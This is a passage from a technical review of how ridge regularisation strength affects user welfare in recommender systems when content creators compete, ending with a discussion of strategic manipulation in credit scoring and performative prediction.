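If the user's tastes are swapped, so that niche is 0.8 and trend is 0.6, the tilt toward trend is also harmful with fixed content. Raising λ from 0 to 1 cuts the chance of recommending the niche video from 83% to about 12% and lowers welfare from 0.766 to about 0.62. Above λ = 0.39, the platform would recommend the wrong kind of video even if the ratings contained no noise.

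With competing creators, welfare falls from about 0.99 to 0.95. The loss is smaller because the creators still put a good deal of niche material into the blend. A low λ works better for this user on both platforms, and competition has little effect on the choice.

Wang and colleagues' general theorems also separate the two kinds of user. They assume that the noise in a rating can't exceed a fairly small limit E. With nine trend videos, one niche video and tastes of 0.8 and 0.6, E must be below 0.48. Normally distributed noise has no limit, so the example above falls slightly outside the theorems.

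### Thresholds with fixed content

For a user who prefers trend videos, welfare with fixed content rises with λ up to a threshold and then stays constant. Write N_T and N_N for the numbers of trend and niche videos, and θ_T and θ_N for the user's true tastes. The threshold is

N_T·N_N·(θ_N − θ_T + 2E) / [N_T·(θ_T − E) − N_N·(θ_N + E)]

or zero if E is at most half the difference between the tastes, since the noise is then too small to reverse their order.

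The formula is derived by assuming the worst possible noise. In the example, suppose ratings can be off by up to 0.3. At worst, all nine trend ratings are 0.3 too low and the niche rating is 0.3 too high, so the platform sees averages of 0.5 and 0.9. At λ = 1 it multiplies these by 0.9 and 0.5, getting 0.45 for both. Any λ above 1 therefore guarantees the right recommendation, and all such values are equally good.

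For a user who prefers niche videos, the order is the other way round. Welfare is constant at first and falls only after λ passes a threshold. As long as the noise limit is below half the difference between the tastes, the threshold is

N_T·N_N·(θ_N − θ_T − 2E) / [N_T·(θ_T + E) − N_N·(θ_N − E)]

Suppose the user's tastes are 0.6 for trend and 0.8 for niche, and the noise limit is 0.05. The platform always recommends the niche video up to λ = 0.18. Welfare then falls until λ reaches 0.66, after which the platform always recommends a trend video. With a noise limit of 0.1 or more, λ = 0 is the only best choice. If the user prefers niche videos so strongly that even the worst noise and the heaviest penalty can't change the ranking, every λ is equally good.

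These formulas follow the derivation in the appendix of Wang and colleagues' paper. The main text has a different formula for the niche case, which gives 0.66 in this example. Welfare stops falling at 0.66, but the main text presents this value as the upper end of the range of best values.

### Why competing creators put a ceiling on λ

When creators copy the estimate, what matters is the ratio of the estimated trend taste to the estimated niche taste. It equals

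(average trend rating / average niche rating) × N_T·(N_N + λ) / [N_N·(N_T + λ)]

The second factor is 1 at λ = 0 and rises toward N_T/N_N as λ grows, so a higher λ always raises the ratio. If noise has made the user look keener on niche videos than they are, raising λ corrects the estimate, at least up to a point. If noise has made them look less keen than they are, any increase in λ makes the estimate worse.

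Once λ is large enough, the ratio is too high whatever the noise turned out to be, and further regularisation always lowers welfare. Wang and colleagues prove that this threshold is finite for both kinds of user, so the best λ has an upper bound.

The bound can be loose. In the trend example with a noise limit of 0.3, the worst noise makes the raw ratio 0.5/0.9, while the true ratio is 0.8/0.6. The estimate is certain to be tilted too far only when the second factor exceeds 2.4, which happens when λ is above about 1.9, higher than the fixed-content threshold of 1. So with ten videos, the two bounds alone don't show that competition lowers the best λ, although a direct calculation can.

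To get a general result, Wang and colleagues let the catalogue grow while keeping the same proportion of trend to niche videos. The typical error in an average of noisy ratings shrinks like 1 divided by the square root of the number of ratings, so with many ratings a small tilt is enough to outweigh almost any likely noise. They show that the upper bound on the best λ with competing creators grows no faster than the number of trend videos to the power 0.5 + α, for any positive α, however small.

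The fixed-content threshold grows in proportion to the catalogue, provided the noise limit is large enough to matter. The bound with competing creators grows more slowly, by little more than a factor of ten when the catalogue becomes a hundred times larger. So for a large enough catalogue, the best λ for a user who prefers trend videos must be lower when creators compete.

The gap in λ is a poor guide to the gap in welfare. Suppose there are 90 trend videos and 10 niche ones, with noise spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3. The fixed-content threshold is 10, but even at λ = 0 the platform recommends the right kind of video more than 99.9% of the time, so raising λ to 10 adds almost nothing. With competing creators, the same increase lowers welfare from about 0.999 to 0.97. A platform with a large, fixed catalogue can therefore choose a high λ but has little need to, while a platform with competing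 creators has a reason to avoid it.

For a user who prefers niche videos, the theorems give upper bounds in both settings, so they don't establish which setting has the lower best λ. The theorems cover only one user at a time. Wang and colleagues extend the result to whole platforms by arguing that most users lean toward trend content, so those users' interests dominate total welfare.

### Many users and four ways to pay creators

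All creators have the same target when there is one user, but with hundreds of users each creator has to decide whom to please, and that choice depends on how the platform pays. Wang and colleagues therefore simulate this case using four payment rules from the 2023 paper by Yao and colleagues.

Suppose the platform recommends one video to a user, and two creators have estimated matches of 0.9 and 0.6 with that user.

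| Payment rule | What a creator earns | Better match | Worse match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Its own estimated match | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Exposure | A share of the user's attention | 1 | 0 |
| Engagement | That share times the user's estimated satisfaction | 0.9 | 0 |
| Backward | Its lead over lower-ranked videos | 0.3 | 0 |

Under the match rule, creators don't affect one another's pay, so they have no reason to avoid a popular topic when it gets crowded. Under the backward rule, a creator earns less as the runner-up catches up, which encourages creators to spread out across topics.

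Crowding can reduce welfare even when the platform knows every user's taste. Yao and colleagues describe a market in which just over half the users want the same trend and each of the others wants a different niche. Under the match, exposure and engagement rules, every creator makes trend videos. This loses about half of the welfare that the creators could have produced if users see only one recommendation, and less if they see more. *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (2023), however, proves that when creators compete for engagement and learn from experience, and users choose with some randomness, the share of welfare lost never exceeds a small constant that depends on that randomness and on K, the number of recommendations each user sees.

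When the platform knows users' tastes, the backward rule can align creators' incentives exactly with user welfare, so a creator who gains by changing a video raises welfare by the same amount. In Wang and colleagues' model, the platform has to calculate payments from its estimates of those tastes. The rule therefore directs creators toward what the platform estimates users want, and it can't correct a bias in those estimates.

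### How the simulated creators search

Finding an exact Nash equilibrium among many creators and users is impractical, so the simulations let creators improve by trial and error. A creator tries a small change to its video in a random direction. It keeps the change if its pay doesn't fall and otherwise goes back to the old video. If this process settles, it reaches a local Nash equilibrium, where no creator can increase its pay with a small change, though a larger change might still increase it.

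Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators*, argue that this is a realistic description of creators because most have expertise in one area and can't easily switch to another. Creators also don't know the whole audience's tastes, so they have to learn what succeeds by making gradual changes.

Competition between creators can also lead to poor outcomes. In one example, there are five creators and five users, with one user in the centre and four around the edges. The best outcome is for each creator to serve a different user, and this is also a Nash equilibrium. But in the simulation, two creators stay with the central user and another settles between two users at the edge, leaving both poorly served. No creator can gain from a small move. When the platform halves the reward for serving the central user, the creators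 spread out.

The simulations of λ therefore test a somewhat different claim from the theorems. They compare fixed content with the videos that creators reach after a limited search from a particular starting point. Such a search is arguably closer to how creators behave, but the result may depend on where they start.

### Synthetic markets

The first simulations use 10 creators and 400 users. Nine creators start with trend videos and one starts with a niche video. In the trend market all users prefer trend videos to some degree, and in the niche market all users prefer niche videos. The noise in ratings is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. Creators search for 800 steps. Wang and colleagues run each market with one recommendation per user and with five.

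In the trend market, the best λ is anything from 10 upward when content is fixed, but between 0 and 1 when creators compete, depending on the payment rule and the number of recommendations. In the niche market, the best λ is close to zero with both fixed content and competing creators, with no clear difference between the two. Both results agree with the theorems, even though the noise here has no upper limit and creators must serve many users at once.

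The markets still closely resemble the theory. The starting catalogue has only two kinds of video, in the same nine-to-one proportion as the worked example, and every user in a market leans the same way. The simulations don't include a market with both kinds of user, so they don't show how large the trend-preferring majority has to be before its interests determine the best λ.

### Experiments based on real ratings

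Wang and colleagues also built simulations from three collections of ratings. MovieLens-100k has 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. Instant-Video has 37,126 Amazon ratings of 1,685 items by 5,130 users. They used Amazon-Music, which also comes from Amazon reviews, for an additional check.

For MovieLens-100k and Instant-Video, they used matrix factorisation, which fits a small set of hidden features to the ratings, to give each user and item a vector with 16 entries. They treated these vectors as the truth and generated new ratings from them, adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. They also picked 10 items at random as the creators' starting videos. The platform estimated tastes from these noisy ratings, and the creators searched for 1,500 steps.

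The table gives the best λ in the main experiments, along with the check on Amazon-Music.

| Data | Videos recommended | Fixed content | Match | Exposure | Engagement | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend market | 1 | 10 or more | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trend market | 5 | 10 or more | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| MovieLens-100k | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| MovieLens-100k | 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
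| Instant-Video | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Instant-Video | 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Amazon-Music | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Amazon-Music | 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Competition lowers the best λ in every row. On the real datasets it typically falls by about half or more, a much smaller change than in the trend market. It also stays above zero. With 10 videos and 16 numbers to estimate for each user, regression without a penalty has no unique solution, and welfare at λ = 0 was so low that Wang and colleagues left it out of several graphs. For a platform with sparse data, the experiments support weakening the penalty but not removing it.

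The best λ is often lowest under the match rule. A plausible reason is that a creator paid by that rule does best with a video that points in the direction of the sum of all users' estimated tastes. Random errors in hundreds of separate estimates largely cancel out in that sum, while a bias that affects most users in the same way doesn't. Variance then does little harm to what creators make, so the platform gains less from reducing it.

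### Where the two best values are equal

The paper's appendix varies the number of creators, how the vectors are calculated and the measure of welfare. With 20 creators and 10 recommendations, the best λ falls from 0.6 to 0.2 under all four payment rules. With 50 creators and 10 recommendations, it falls only to 0.4. With 50 creators and 20 recommendations, it falls to 0.2 under the match rule and to 0.4 under the exposure and backward rules, but stays at 0.6 under the engagement rule.

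Wang and colleagues also calculated the vectors with a method based on a neural network instead of their original one. With 10 creators and one recommendation, the best λ is then 0.8 without competition. Competition leaves it at 0.8 under the backward rule but lowers it to 0.4 or 0.2 under the other three. With five recommendations, competition lowers it under every rule, to between 0.2 and 0.6. With 20 creators and 10 recommendations, competition lowers it from 1.0 to 0.4 or less.

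The remaining ties appear when the platform maximises Nash social welfare, which multiplies users' utilities instead of adding them and so gives more weight to users who get little. On MovieLens-100k with five recommendations, the best λ is 0.2 both with fixed content and with competing creators under all four payment rules. The fixed-content value is 0.8 under ordinary welfare, so the extra weight on badly served users has already lowered λ, and competition lowers it no further. With one recommendation, competition still lowers it, from 0.6 to 0.4 or 0.2.

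Outside the synthetic markets, there are 64 comparisons in the main experiments and appendix between the best λ for fixed content and the best λ when creators compete under a payment rule. Competition lowers the best λ in 58 of them and leaves it unchanged in the other six. But the comparisons are far from independent, since many use the same ratings and the same fixed-content result. The reported values also move in steps of 0.1 or 0.2, and the appendix tables give no margins of error, so a fall from 0.4 to 0.3 on Instant-Video is weaker evidence than a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 on MovieLens-100k.

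The only reported increases in the best λ are in the niche market with Nash social welfare and five recommendations, where it rises from 0 with fixed content to 0.01 under the match and backward rules. These differences are too small to matter much, but they fit the theory, which doesn't predict that competition will lower the best λ for users who prefer niche videos.

### What the simulations leave untested

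Wang, Xu and Li (2026) published their paper at KDD, a data-mining conference, and released the code as *C3BV*, so other researchers can change the markets and rerun the simulations. All the creators in the simulations are computer programs, and even the experiments based on real datasets use generated ratings. Wang and colleagues didn't test different values of λ on a live platform.

The closest live evidence is a three-week experiment that Yao and colleagues (2024) ran on a large short-video platform. They gave more weight to groups of users whom the existing videos served poorly, and reported statistically significant gains in engagement and content diversity. Across hundreds of topics, they also found a correlation of 0.2 between how often the platform delivered videos on a topic and how many videos creators made about it.

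That correlation is weak, and it could partly arise because the platform showed more of what creators were already making. Still, the experiment suggests that a platform can influence creators within weeks by changing which viewers it rewards them for serving. Changing λ would send creators a less direct signal, because they would see only its effect on which videos the platform recommends. To respond as the model predicts, they would have to notice that effect and change their videos.

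## Which assumptions the lower-bias result depends on

The model of Wang and colleagues is simple enough to rework with one assumption changed at a time. They don't do this, so the calculations below are derived from their definitions, except for those taken from another source.

### A platform that can post any estimate

A video s is worth s·u to a user whose true taste is u. Given the ratings and a prior belief about tastes, its expected worth is s·m, where m is the posterior mean of u. If the content is fixed, the platform does best by ranking videos by s·m. If creators compete for a single user, the recommended videos all point in the direction of the estimate the platform posts, and s·m is largest when that estimate points in the same direction as m. So m is the best estimate to post with or without competition.

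The gap between the two best λ values arises because the platform has to use ridge regression toward zero and because the best λ is defined for one true taste, averaging only over the noise. If that taste leans toward trend videos, an estimate that tilts toward trend does no harm to a platform with fixed content. Averaging over a prior that also covered users who prefer niche videos would include the harm the tilt does to them.

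Ridge toward zero is the posterior mean for a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. *Optimal ridge regularization revisited* (2026) notes that this prior is also equally wide in every direction. If tastes followed such a distribution, ridge with the right λ would be best in both settings. But tastes in the model can't be negative, so the average taste is above zero. Pulling every estimate toward zero then causes the most distortion for the tastes on which the platform has the fewest ratings.

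### Shrinking toward the average user

Ridge can also shrink toward a target other than zero. The resulting estimate is the posterior mean under a normal prior centred on that target, as *Transfer learning of regression models from a sequence of datasets* (2020) explains. The natural target here is the average user.

Suppose the average taste is 0.8 for trend and 0.6 for niche, and the catalogue again has nine trend videos and one niche video. The table uses λ = 1 and assumes that the rating errors happen to cancel, so only bias remains.

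| User's taste (trend, niche) | Estimate, shrinking to zero | Welfare, competing creators | Estimate, shrinking to average | Welfare, competing creators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.6 | 0.72, 0.30 | 0.969 | 0.80, 0.60 | 1.000 |
| 0.6, 0.8 | 0.54, 0.40 | 0.958 | 0.62, 0.70 | 0.997 |

Shrinking to the average is better than shrinking to zero for both users, including the one who differs from the average. It also ranks the second user's tastes correctly, which shrinking to zero does not. If λ is very large, the second user's welfare is 0.96 when the target is the average and 0.71 when it is zero.

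If tastes are spread normally around the average, with the same variance τ² in every direction, the best λ is σ²/τ² both with fixed content and when creators compete for one user. The gap disappears. (Normally distributed tastes can be negative, so this is an approximation that works when the average is well above zero.)

A platform can estimate the average from everyone's ratings, and *Efficient Empirical Bayes prediction under check loss using Asymptotic Risk Estimates* (2015) studies shrinkage toward averages of this kind. One way to shrink toward the average is to subtract the rating it predicts from each actual rating and run ordinary ridge regression on the remainder. A platform that subtracts each video's average rating before fitting user tastes already does something close to this, and the lower-bias result is a weaker guide for it.

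Ridge regression that shrinks toward zero is a standard tool, and an engineer who can adjust λ but not the shrinkage target still needs to know whether to raise or lower λ.

### Creators who choose among users

The posterior-mean argument fails when creators have many users to choose from, because the estimates then also affect which users are worth serving. Suppose ten creators compete under the engagement rule and split the payment for a user when they tie. Of 100 users, 92 want only trend videos and 8 want only niche ones, and the platform knows this. If all ten creators make trend videos, each earns 9.2. A creator who switched to niche videos would earn 8, so nobody switches, and welfare is 92 out of a possible 100.

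Now suppose the platform deliberately records two of the trend users as niche fans. Switching to niche videos now earns a creator 10 instead of 9, so one creator switches. Welfare rises to 98 because the eight real niche fans get videos they want, even though the two mislabelled users don't.

Ridge shrinkage toward zero pushes creators the other way. In an example with 90 trend users and 10 niche users, the platform estimates tastes from noiseless ratings of the nine-to-one catalogue. At λ = 0, nine creators serve trend users and one serves niche users. Each earns 10, and welfare is 100. At λ = 1, the platform values a perfect trend match at 0.9 but a perfect niche match at only 0.5. The niche creator would earn 5 by staying and 8.1 by switching to trend videos, so it switches. The niche users then get nothing, and welfare falls to 90. The niche creator switches at any λ above about 0.13.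 If content were fixed, λ would not affect welfare, because it never changes which kind of video a user gets.

This example supports Wang and colleagues in a way that their one-user theorems don't cover. It also suggests a more direct remedy: changing the payments. Because welfare is linear in taste, expected welfare equals the welfare calculated by treating the posterior means as the true tastes. The backward rule, calculated from posterior means, could therefore align creators' incentives with expected welfare without distorting the estimates.

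In *Performative Recommendation* (2023), Eilat and Rosenfeld use estimates as incentives. They train user vectors to rank items accurately, but add a penalty if the items that creators are likely to make in response would be too similar. They tested this on Yelp data for 236 users and 1,520 restaurants, with simulated responses over ten rounds of retraining. Training for accuracy alone reduced diversity by about 40%. The penalty kept diversity steady and lowered a ranking score that runs from 0 to 1 by at most 0.02. They measured diversity and ranking accuracy, not welfare, so the gain to users is uncertain.

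### An evenly sampled catalogue

Ridge changes the direction of an estimate only if the platform has more data on some tastes than on others. With five trend videos and five niche ones, ridge multiplies both average ratings by 5/(5 + λ). The estimate gets shorter but points the same way, so the creators who copy it make the same videos at every λ, and rankings of fixed content don't change either. So λ has no effect on welfare in either setting, whatever the noise level.

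Wang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming more trend videos than niche ones. How far λ turns the average estimate depends heavily on how uneven the catalogue is. For a user with tastes of 0.8 and 0.6, λ = 1 turns it by about 14 degrees with nine trend videos and one niche video, but by only about 2 degrees with six trend videos and four niche ones.

An uneven catalogue is a reasonable assumption, since popular styles attract both more creators and more ratings. The experiments on real ratings are an extreme case, because ten videos can cover at most ten of the sixteen dimensions of taste. For any positive λ, the estimate is therefore exactly zero in at least six directions, and creators who copy it get no signal to explore them, even if their users would like the results. Lowering λ doesn't change this, but showing users more varied videos would help.

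### Users with one strong taste

When creators compete, a λ close to zero isn't always best. For example, suppose the catalogue is nine-to-one, rating noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, and a user's tastes are 0.99 for trend and 0.14 for niche. Welfare is then about 0.98 at λ = 0, 0.993 at λ = 3 and 0.992 when λ is very large. The platform has only one niche rating, and for a taste this weak the rating is mostly noise. Setting λ = 3 turns the average estimate about 5 degrees away from the user's true tastes but cuts the random spread from about 11 degrees to 4.

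These figures allow negative estimates, which the model rules out. If the platform replaces a negative niche estimate with zero, welfare is about 0.988 at λ = 0 and 0.995 at λ = 3, so the benefit is smaller but still there.

With fixed content, the platform recommends a trend video to this user more than 99.99% of the time at every λ, so the choice of λ hardly matters. The formal ordering still holds, because with normal noise a higher λ always makes the fixed-content platform very slightly more reliable. But for this user, only competition creates a practical reason to regularise, so advice to use less regularisation would be bad for a platform that uses none.

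Some amount of shrinkage always reduces total squared error, but shrinkage is not guaranteed to improve the direction of the estimate. For this catalogue, expanding the welfare formula for small noise gives a rough rule that a little regularisation helps if the trend taste is more than about 1.36 times the niche taste. The user with tastes of 0.8 and 0.6 has a ratio of 1.33, just below that threshold, which explains why the best λ for that user was close to zero.

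Wang and colleagues can fairly answer that their theorem gives only an upper bound on λ. The theorem also assumes less noise than in this case. With a niche taste of 0.14, it requires every rating to be off by less than 0.112. In their simulations with real ratings, the best λ stayed above zero.

### What is at stake in a large catalogue

The general proof that competition lowers λ relies on the fixed-content threshold growing in proportion to the size of the catalogue. That threshold protects the user against the worst possible noise, which is extremely unlikely in a large catalogue.

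Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often an average of bounded, independent errors can stray far from zero, makes this precise. Let Δ be the difference between the user's trend and niche tastes, and E the noise limit. With no regularisation, the chance of recommending the wrong kind of video is at most

exp(−Δ²·N_T·N_N / [2E²·(N_T + N_N)])

where N_T and N_N are again the numbers of trend and niche videos. A mistake costs the user Δ, so raising λ can never gain more than Δ times this chance. For tastes of 0.8 and 0.6 and E = 0.3, the numbers are:

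| Trend and niche videos | Fixed-content threshold for λ | Chance of a mistake at λ = 0 | Most that raising λ can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 1 | At most 82% | 0.16 |
| 90 and 10 | 10 | At most 14% | 0.03 |
| 900 and 100 | 100 | At most 2 in a billion | Under a billionth |

The threshold rises tenfold with each row while the welfare it protects shrinks exponentially.

Wang and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality in their proof only for competing creators, where they ignore noise that is too unlikely to matter. For fixed content, they require the right recommendation under any noise. If they ignored unlikely noise in both cases, the fixed-content threshold would fall to zero once the catalogue was large enough, and the theorem would no longer distinguish the two platforms.

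A platform with competing creators would still lose about 3% of welfare in every row by using the fixed-content threshold. But no platform has much reason to use a λ of 100 here. With 1,000 videos, λ = 1 rotates the average estimate by about a quarter of a degree, and either kind of platform could use that value safely.

The result is easier to defend in small samples. The model assumes that every user rates every video, so a large catalogue means a lot of data on each user. Real users rate few videos, with about 106 ratings per user in MovieLens-100k and about 7 in Instant-Video. With seven ratings, noise can easily reverse a ranking, and the choice of λ matters. The theorem about growing catalogues doesn't apply to small samples, so the evidence for them comes from direct calculation and the simulations.

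### What creators are paid for

Paying every creator the same amount meets Wang and colleagues' condition that a closer match must never lower a creator's pay. Creators then gain nothing by changing their content, so the original catalogue is a Nash equilibrium, where the best λ is the same as with fixed content. A catalogue of copies is also an equilibrium, as is every catalogue in between, so the model doesn't predict which one creators will produce.

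The proof that creators copy the estimate assumes that switching to a closer match is always profitable, but it isn't under a flat payment. The proof holds if the switch is required to earn a strictly higher reward. The simulations aren't affected, because all four payment rules reward the switch when it matters.

The assumption about how creators are paid limits which platforms the result describes. A service that buys films for a flat fee gives producers no direct reason to try to raise its estimates. A platform that pays a bonus for any match above a threshold gives creators a reason to reach the threshold but not to go beyond it.

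### Videos that are costly to change or blend

Creators in the model can turn a trend video into any other content without penalty. Eilat and Rosenfeld instead penalize them by α times the squared distance between the old content and the new. If a creator's original content is x and the estimate points in direction v, the creator's new content points in the direction of v + 2αx. With α = 0, the new content points in the same direction as the estimate, and with α = 0.5, it points halfway between x and v.

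The table applies their formula to the user with tastes of 0.8 and 0.6, again without noise. The recommended video comes from a creator who started with a trend video.

| λ | Copies the estimate | Goes halfway | Doesn't change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.949 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.969 | 0.902 | 0.800 |
| very large | 0.847 | 0.824 | 0.800 |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 does more damage when creators respond only halfway. Their videos already contain too little niche material, and the tilt toward trend removes more of it. A halfway response also halves the effect of random errors, so the platform gains less from reducing variance. The case for a low λ is therefore stronger when costs are moderate, but it disappears when they are prohibitive.

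Here even the posterior mean is no longer ideal. Suppose the platform knows exactly that this user's taste is 37 degrees from pure trend. If it exaggerates the niche part and posts a direction 44 degrees from pure trend, the creator's halfway video improves from 0.949 to 0.967.

A more serious problem is the assumption about blending. Wang and colleagues require every video vector to have length 1, so a video can have entries of 0.8 and 0.6, which add up to 1.4, while a video with only one trait has a total of 1. A creator who blends therefore gets more content in total than one who specialises. This suits traits that don't displace each other, as in a film that is both funny and frightening, but it suits a ten-minute video less well if each minute goes to one topic or the other.

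Suppose instead that the entries have to add up to 1. For this user, a pure trend video is still worth 0.8, while an even blend is worth only 0.7. Creators responding to the estimate would make only whichever kind has the higher estimated taste. The platform then only has to rank the two tastes correctly, as it does with fixed content, so a tilt toward trend does this user no harm and the lower-bias result no longer holds.

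*Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) allows for both kinds of blending. Each producer chooses a genre, which is the direction of its content vector, and a quality, which is the vector's size. The production cost is size raised to the power β, under whichever measure of size the analyst chooses, and a producer earns 1 for each user it wins. In one example, size is ordinary length, and two producers compete for two users whose tastes have nothing in common. Both producers can make the same genre in equilibrium only if β is 2 or less. When β is above 2, they randomise over infinitely many blends, and they can earn a profit because there is less competition in each genre.

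Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that the platform knows users' tastes exactly, so their model has no λ, but an estimate for a single user is easy to add. If size is ordinary length, creators win with the least effort by pointing in the estimated direction, and Wang and colleagues' argument still holds when quality is added. If size is the sum of the entries, the argument fails in the way just described.

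### Effort and output

When quality is costly to produce, the length of the estimate can matter as well as its direction. Suppose the platform pays a creator its estimated match, and making a video of quality q costs the creator q²/2. If ridge multiplies the estimated match by c, the creator chooses q = c. A penalty that halves the estimate therefore halves quality, even in an evenly sampled catalogue where λ otherwise has no effect. This is another argument for a low λ, though the platform could offset the loss by doubling its rate of pay.

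Creators' output can respond in the opposite way. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) models creators who stick to their own topics and choose how much to make. The platform divides each user's attention among them in proportion to output times exp(b × match), where a higher b means more precise matching. More precise matching pleases users but discourages production.

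An example with two creators competing for one user shows why. Their matches are 1 and 0.5, and each unit of output costs 1. If b = 0, the average match is 0.75 and the two creators make 0.5 units between them. If b = 4, the average match is 0.94, but total output falls to 0.21. The creator with the worse match has little chance of winning the user's attention, so the other doesn't need to produce much to keep it.

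In this formula, shrinking all the matches by a common factor has the same effect as lowering b. Stronger regularisation would therefore raise production, whereas it lowers quality in the example above. A platform that can set b directly does not need to use λ to adjust production, but one that changes λ and leaves b alone will change production as well.

The result also depends on when the noise occurs. In Wang and colleagues' model, the platform makes its errors before creators act, so creators know exactly what they have to match. On a real platform, some of the noise comes afterwards, when the platform estimates a new video's quality from its first few views. Variance from this later noise weakens the reward for effort. Suppose two equally good videos compete, and the error in the platform's estimate of each has a standard deviation of 0.2. A creator who improves one of them by 0.1 raises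 its chance of winning from 50% to 64%. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the same improvement raises it to 92%.

*Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) finds a related problem when new creators have to pass a test before the platform promotes them. If early exposure is scarce and the bar is much too low or too high, extra quality hardly changes whether entrants pass, so they have little reason to provide it. More testing helps, but shrinking all the estimates equally doesn't, because it leaves their order unchanged. Few models combine effort with estimation error. *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (2025) assumes that the platform observes quality exactly and identifies noisy assessment as a gap for future work.

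### Platforms that keep learning

Wang and colleagues' platform estimates tastes once. If it estimated them again using only the videos creators made in response, and those videos all pointed in the same direction, ridge could change the estimate's length but not its direction. No later choice of λ would then correct an error in the first estimate's direction, whether the error came from bias or noise. To correct it, the platform would need to keep in circulation some videos that point in other directions.

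Repeated learning also affects effort. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2026) studies creators who make a new video every round and care about future recommendations. The platform uses a standard learning algorithm called Hedge, which favours creators whose past videos matched users well. A learning rate η controls how strongly it responds to that record. Typical versions lower η over time, roughly in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds.

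Effort then provably falls toward zero. For example, if creators value each round's earnings 10% less than the previous round's and the cost of effort is effort squared, effort can't exceed 9η. If η is 1 divided by the square root of the number of rounds, the limit is about 0.9 for 100 rounds and 0.09 for 10,000. With 10,000 rounds, one good video barely changes a creator's chance of being recommended, and most of the benefit comes too late to justify the effort.

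A low η works much like strong regularisation, because it keeps the platform from reacting to a few lucky results. Hu and colleagues don't study ridge or vary λ, but they find that an algorithm that guards too strongly against noise can reduce the quality of what creators make, which is consistent with the lower-bias result. Raising η doesn't reliably fix this, since the game may then have no symmetric equilibrium in which creators stick to definite choices.

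Their own solution is to stop recommending any creator whose effort falls below a set standard. With ten creators and the same costs, a standard just under 0.3 keeps effort at that level in every round except the last. If the standard were much higher, creators would rather give up and be dropped. A more elaborate version gives each creator a separate standard and audience, so that they don't all divide the same reward. The welfare it guarantees doesn't fall as the number of creators grows.

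These rules require the platform to see exactly what every creator made. With noisy measurements, it would sometimes expel creators who had met the standard, and that risk would weaken the incentive to meet it. A platform that enforces quality this way therefore has a stronger reason to reduce variance than one that only recommends. Hu and colleagues leave open how to adapt the rules for a platform that gets feedback only on the videos it recommends.

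## People who change the data they are judged on

The creators in the last two sections change only what they offer, but loan applicants change the data they are judged on by opening an account or paying down a card just before the lender looks. Economists associate this problem with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people are rewarded for raising it.

### A lender who expects gaming

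Suppose applicants' honest credit scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and those with an honest score of 6 or more repay. Raising the reported score costs an applicant 1 per point, and getting the loan is worth 2. The lender approves everyone whose reported score reaches a cutoff.

A cutoff of 6 would be perfectly accurate if nobody inflated their score. But applicants with honest scores between 4 and 6 find it worthwhile to inflate them to 6, so the lender misjudges 20% of applicants. A cutoff of 8 restores perfect accuracy, because only applicants who would repay find it worthwhile to reach 8. However, applicants with honest scores between 6 and 8 now have to inflate them to get a loan they already deserved.

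A lender who announces 8 is a Stackelberg leader. Brückner and Scheffer (2011) studied such prediction games. Their method puts people's best responses inside the function that the learner minimises, according to Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. Hardt and colleagues (2016) developed the idea for yes-or-no decisions in early work on strategic classification. They proved that finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently, but they also gave an efficient algorithm for some kinds of cost. Gamba and Hennessy note in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* that these include costs proportional to the change, as in the loan example, but not costs that grow with its square.

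### Stable rules and optimal rules

A lender who simply refits the cutoff to each year's data may never reach 8. At a cutoff of 6, the lender sees that nearly all applicants who score exactly 6 default, so it raises the cutoff slightly. The next applicants bunch at the new cutoff, and the lender raises it again. When the cutoff reaches 7, the applicants bunched there have honest scores between 5 and 7, and half of them repay. The lender no longer gains by rejecting them, so it stops raising the cutoff and still makes mistakes on 10% of applicants.

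In research on performative prediction, a fixed-point rule is called "stable" and the rule a Stackelberg leader would choose is called "optimal". D(θ) denotes the data people produce under rule θ. A stable rule θ′ has the lowest error of any rule on D(θ′), while an optimal rule has the lowest error when each rule θ is evaluated on its own data, D(θ).

In the example, every cutoff from 7 to 8 is stable, but only 8 is optimal. So even when the optimal rule is stable, refitting can settle on a worse one.

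Perfect accuracy is possible here because everyone can inflate a score equally well. If half the applicants couldn't inflate theirs at all, any cutoff between 6 and 8 would misclassify 10% of applicants. The lender can't tell the two groups apart, so lowering the cutoff admits more unqualified applicants who inflate their scores, and raising it excludes more qualified applicants who can't.

### When some people game more than others

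In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study this problem for a designer who gives each person a number, such as a credit limit or a search ranking. Each person has a natural action η, which they would take if nothing depended on it, and a gaming ability γ. For a website, η might be its real relevance to a search, and γ might be its owner's skill at search engine optimisation.

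The designer wants the allocation to be as close as possible to η but sees only the action x. The rule is a straight line, w·x + w₀. Each person's payoff is the allocation minus a cost of (x − η)²/(2mγ), where m measures how easy the data are to manipulate. Raising x by one more unit gains w and costs (x − η)/(mγ), so people stop where these are equal:

x = η + m·w·γ

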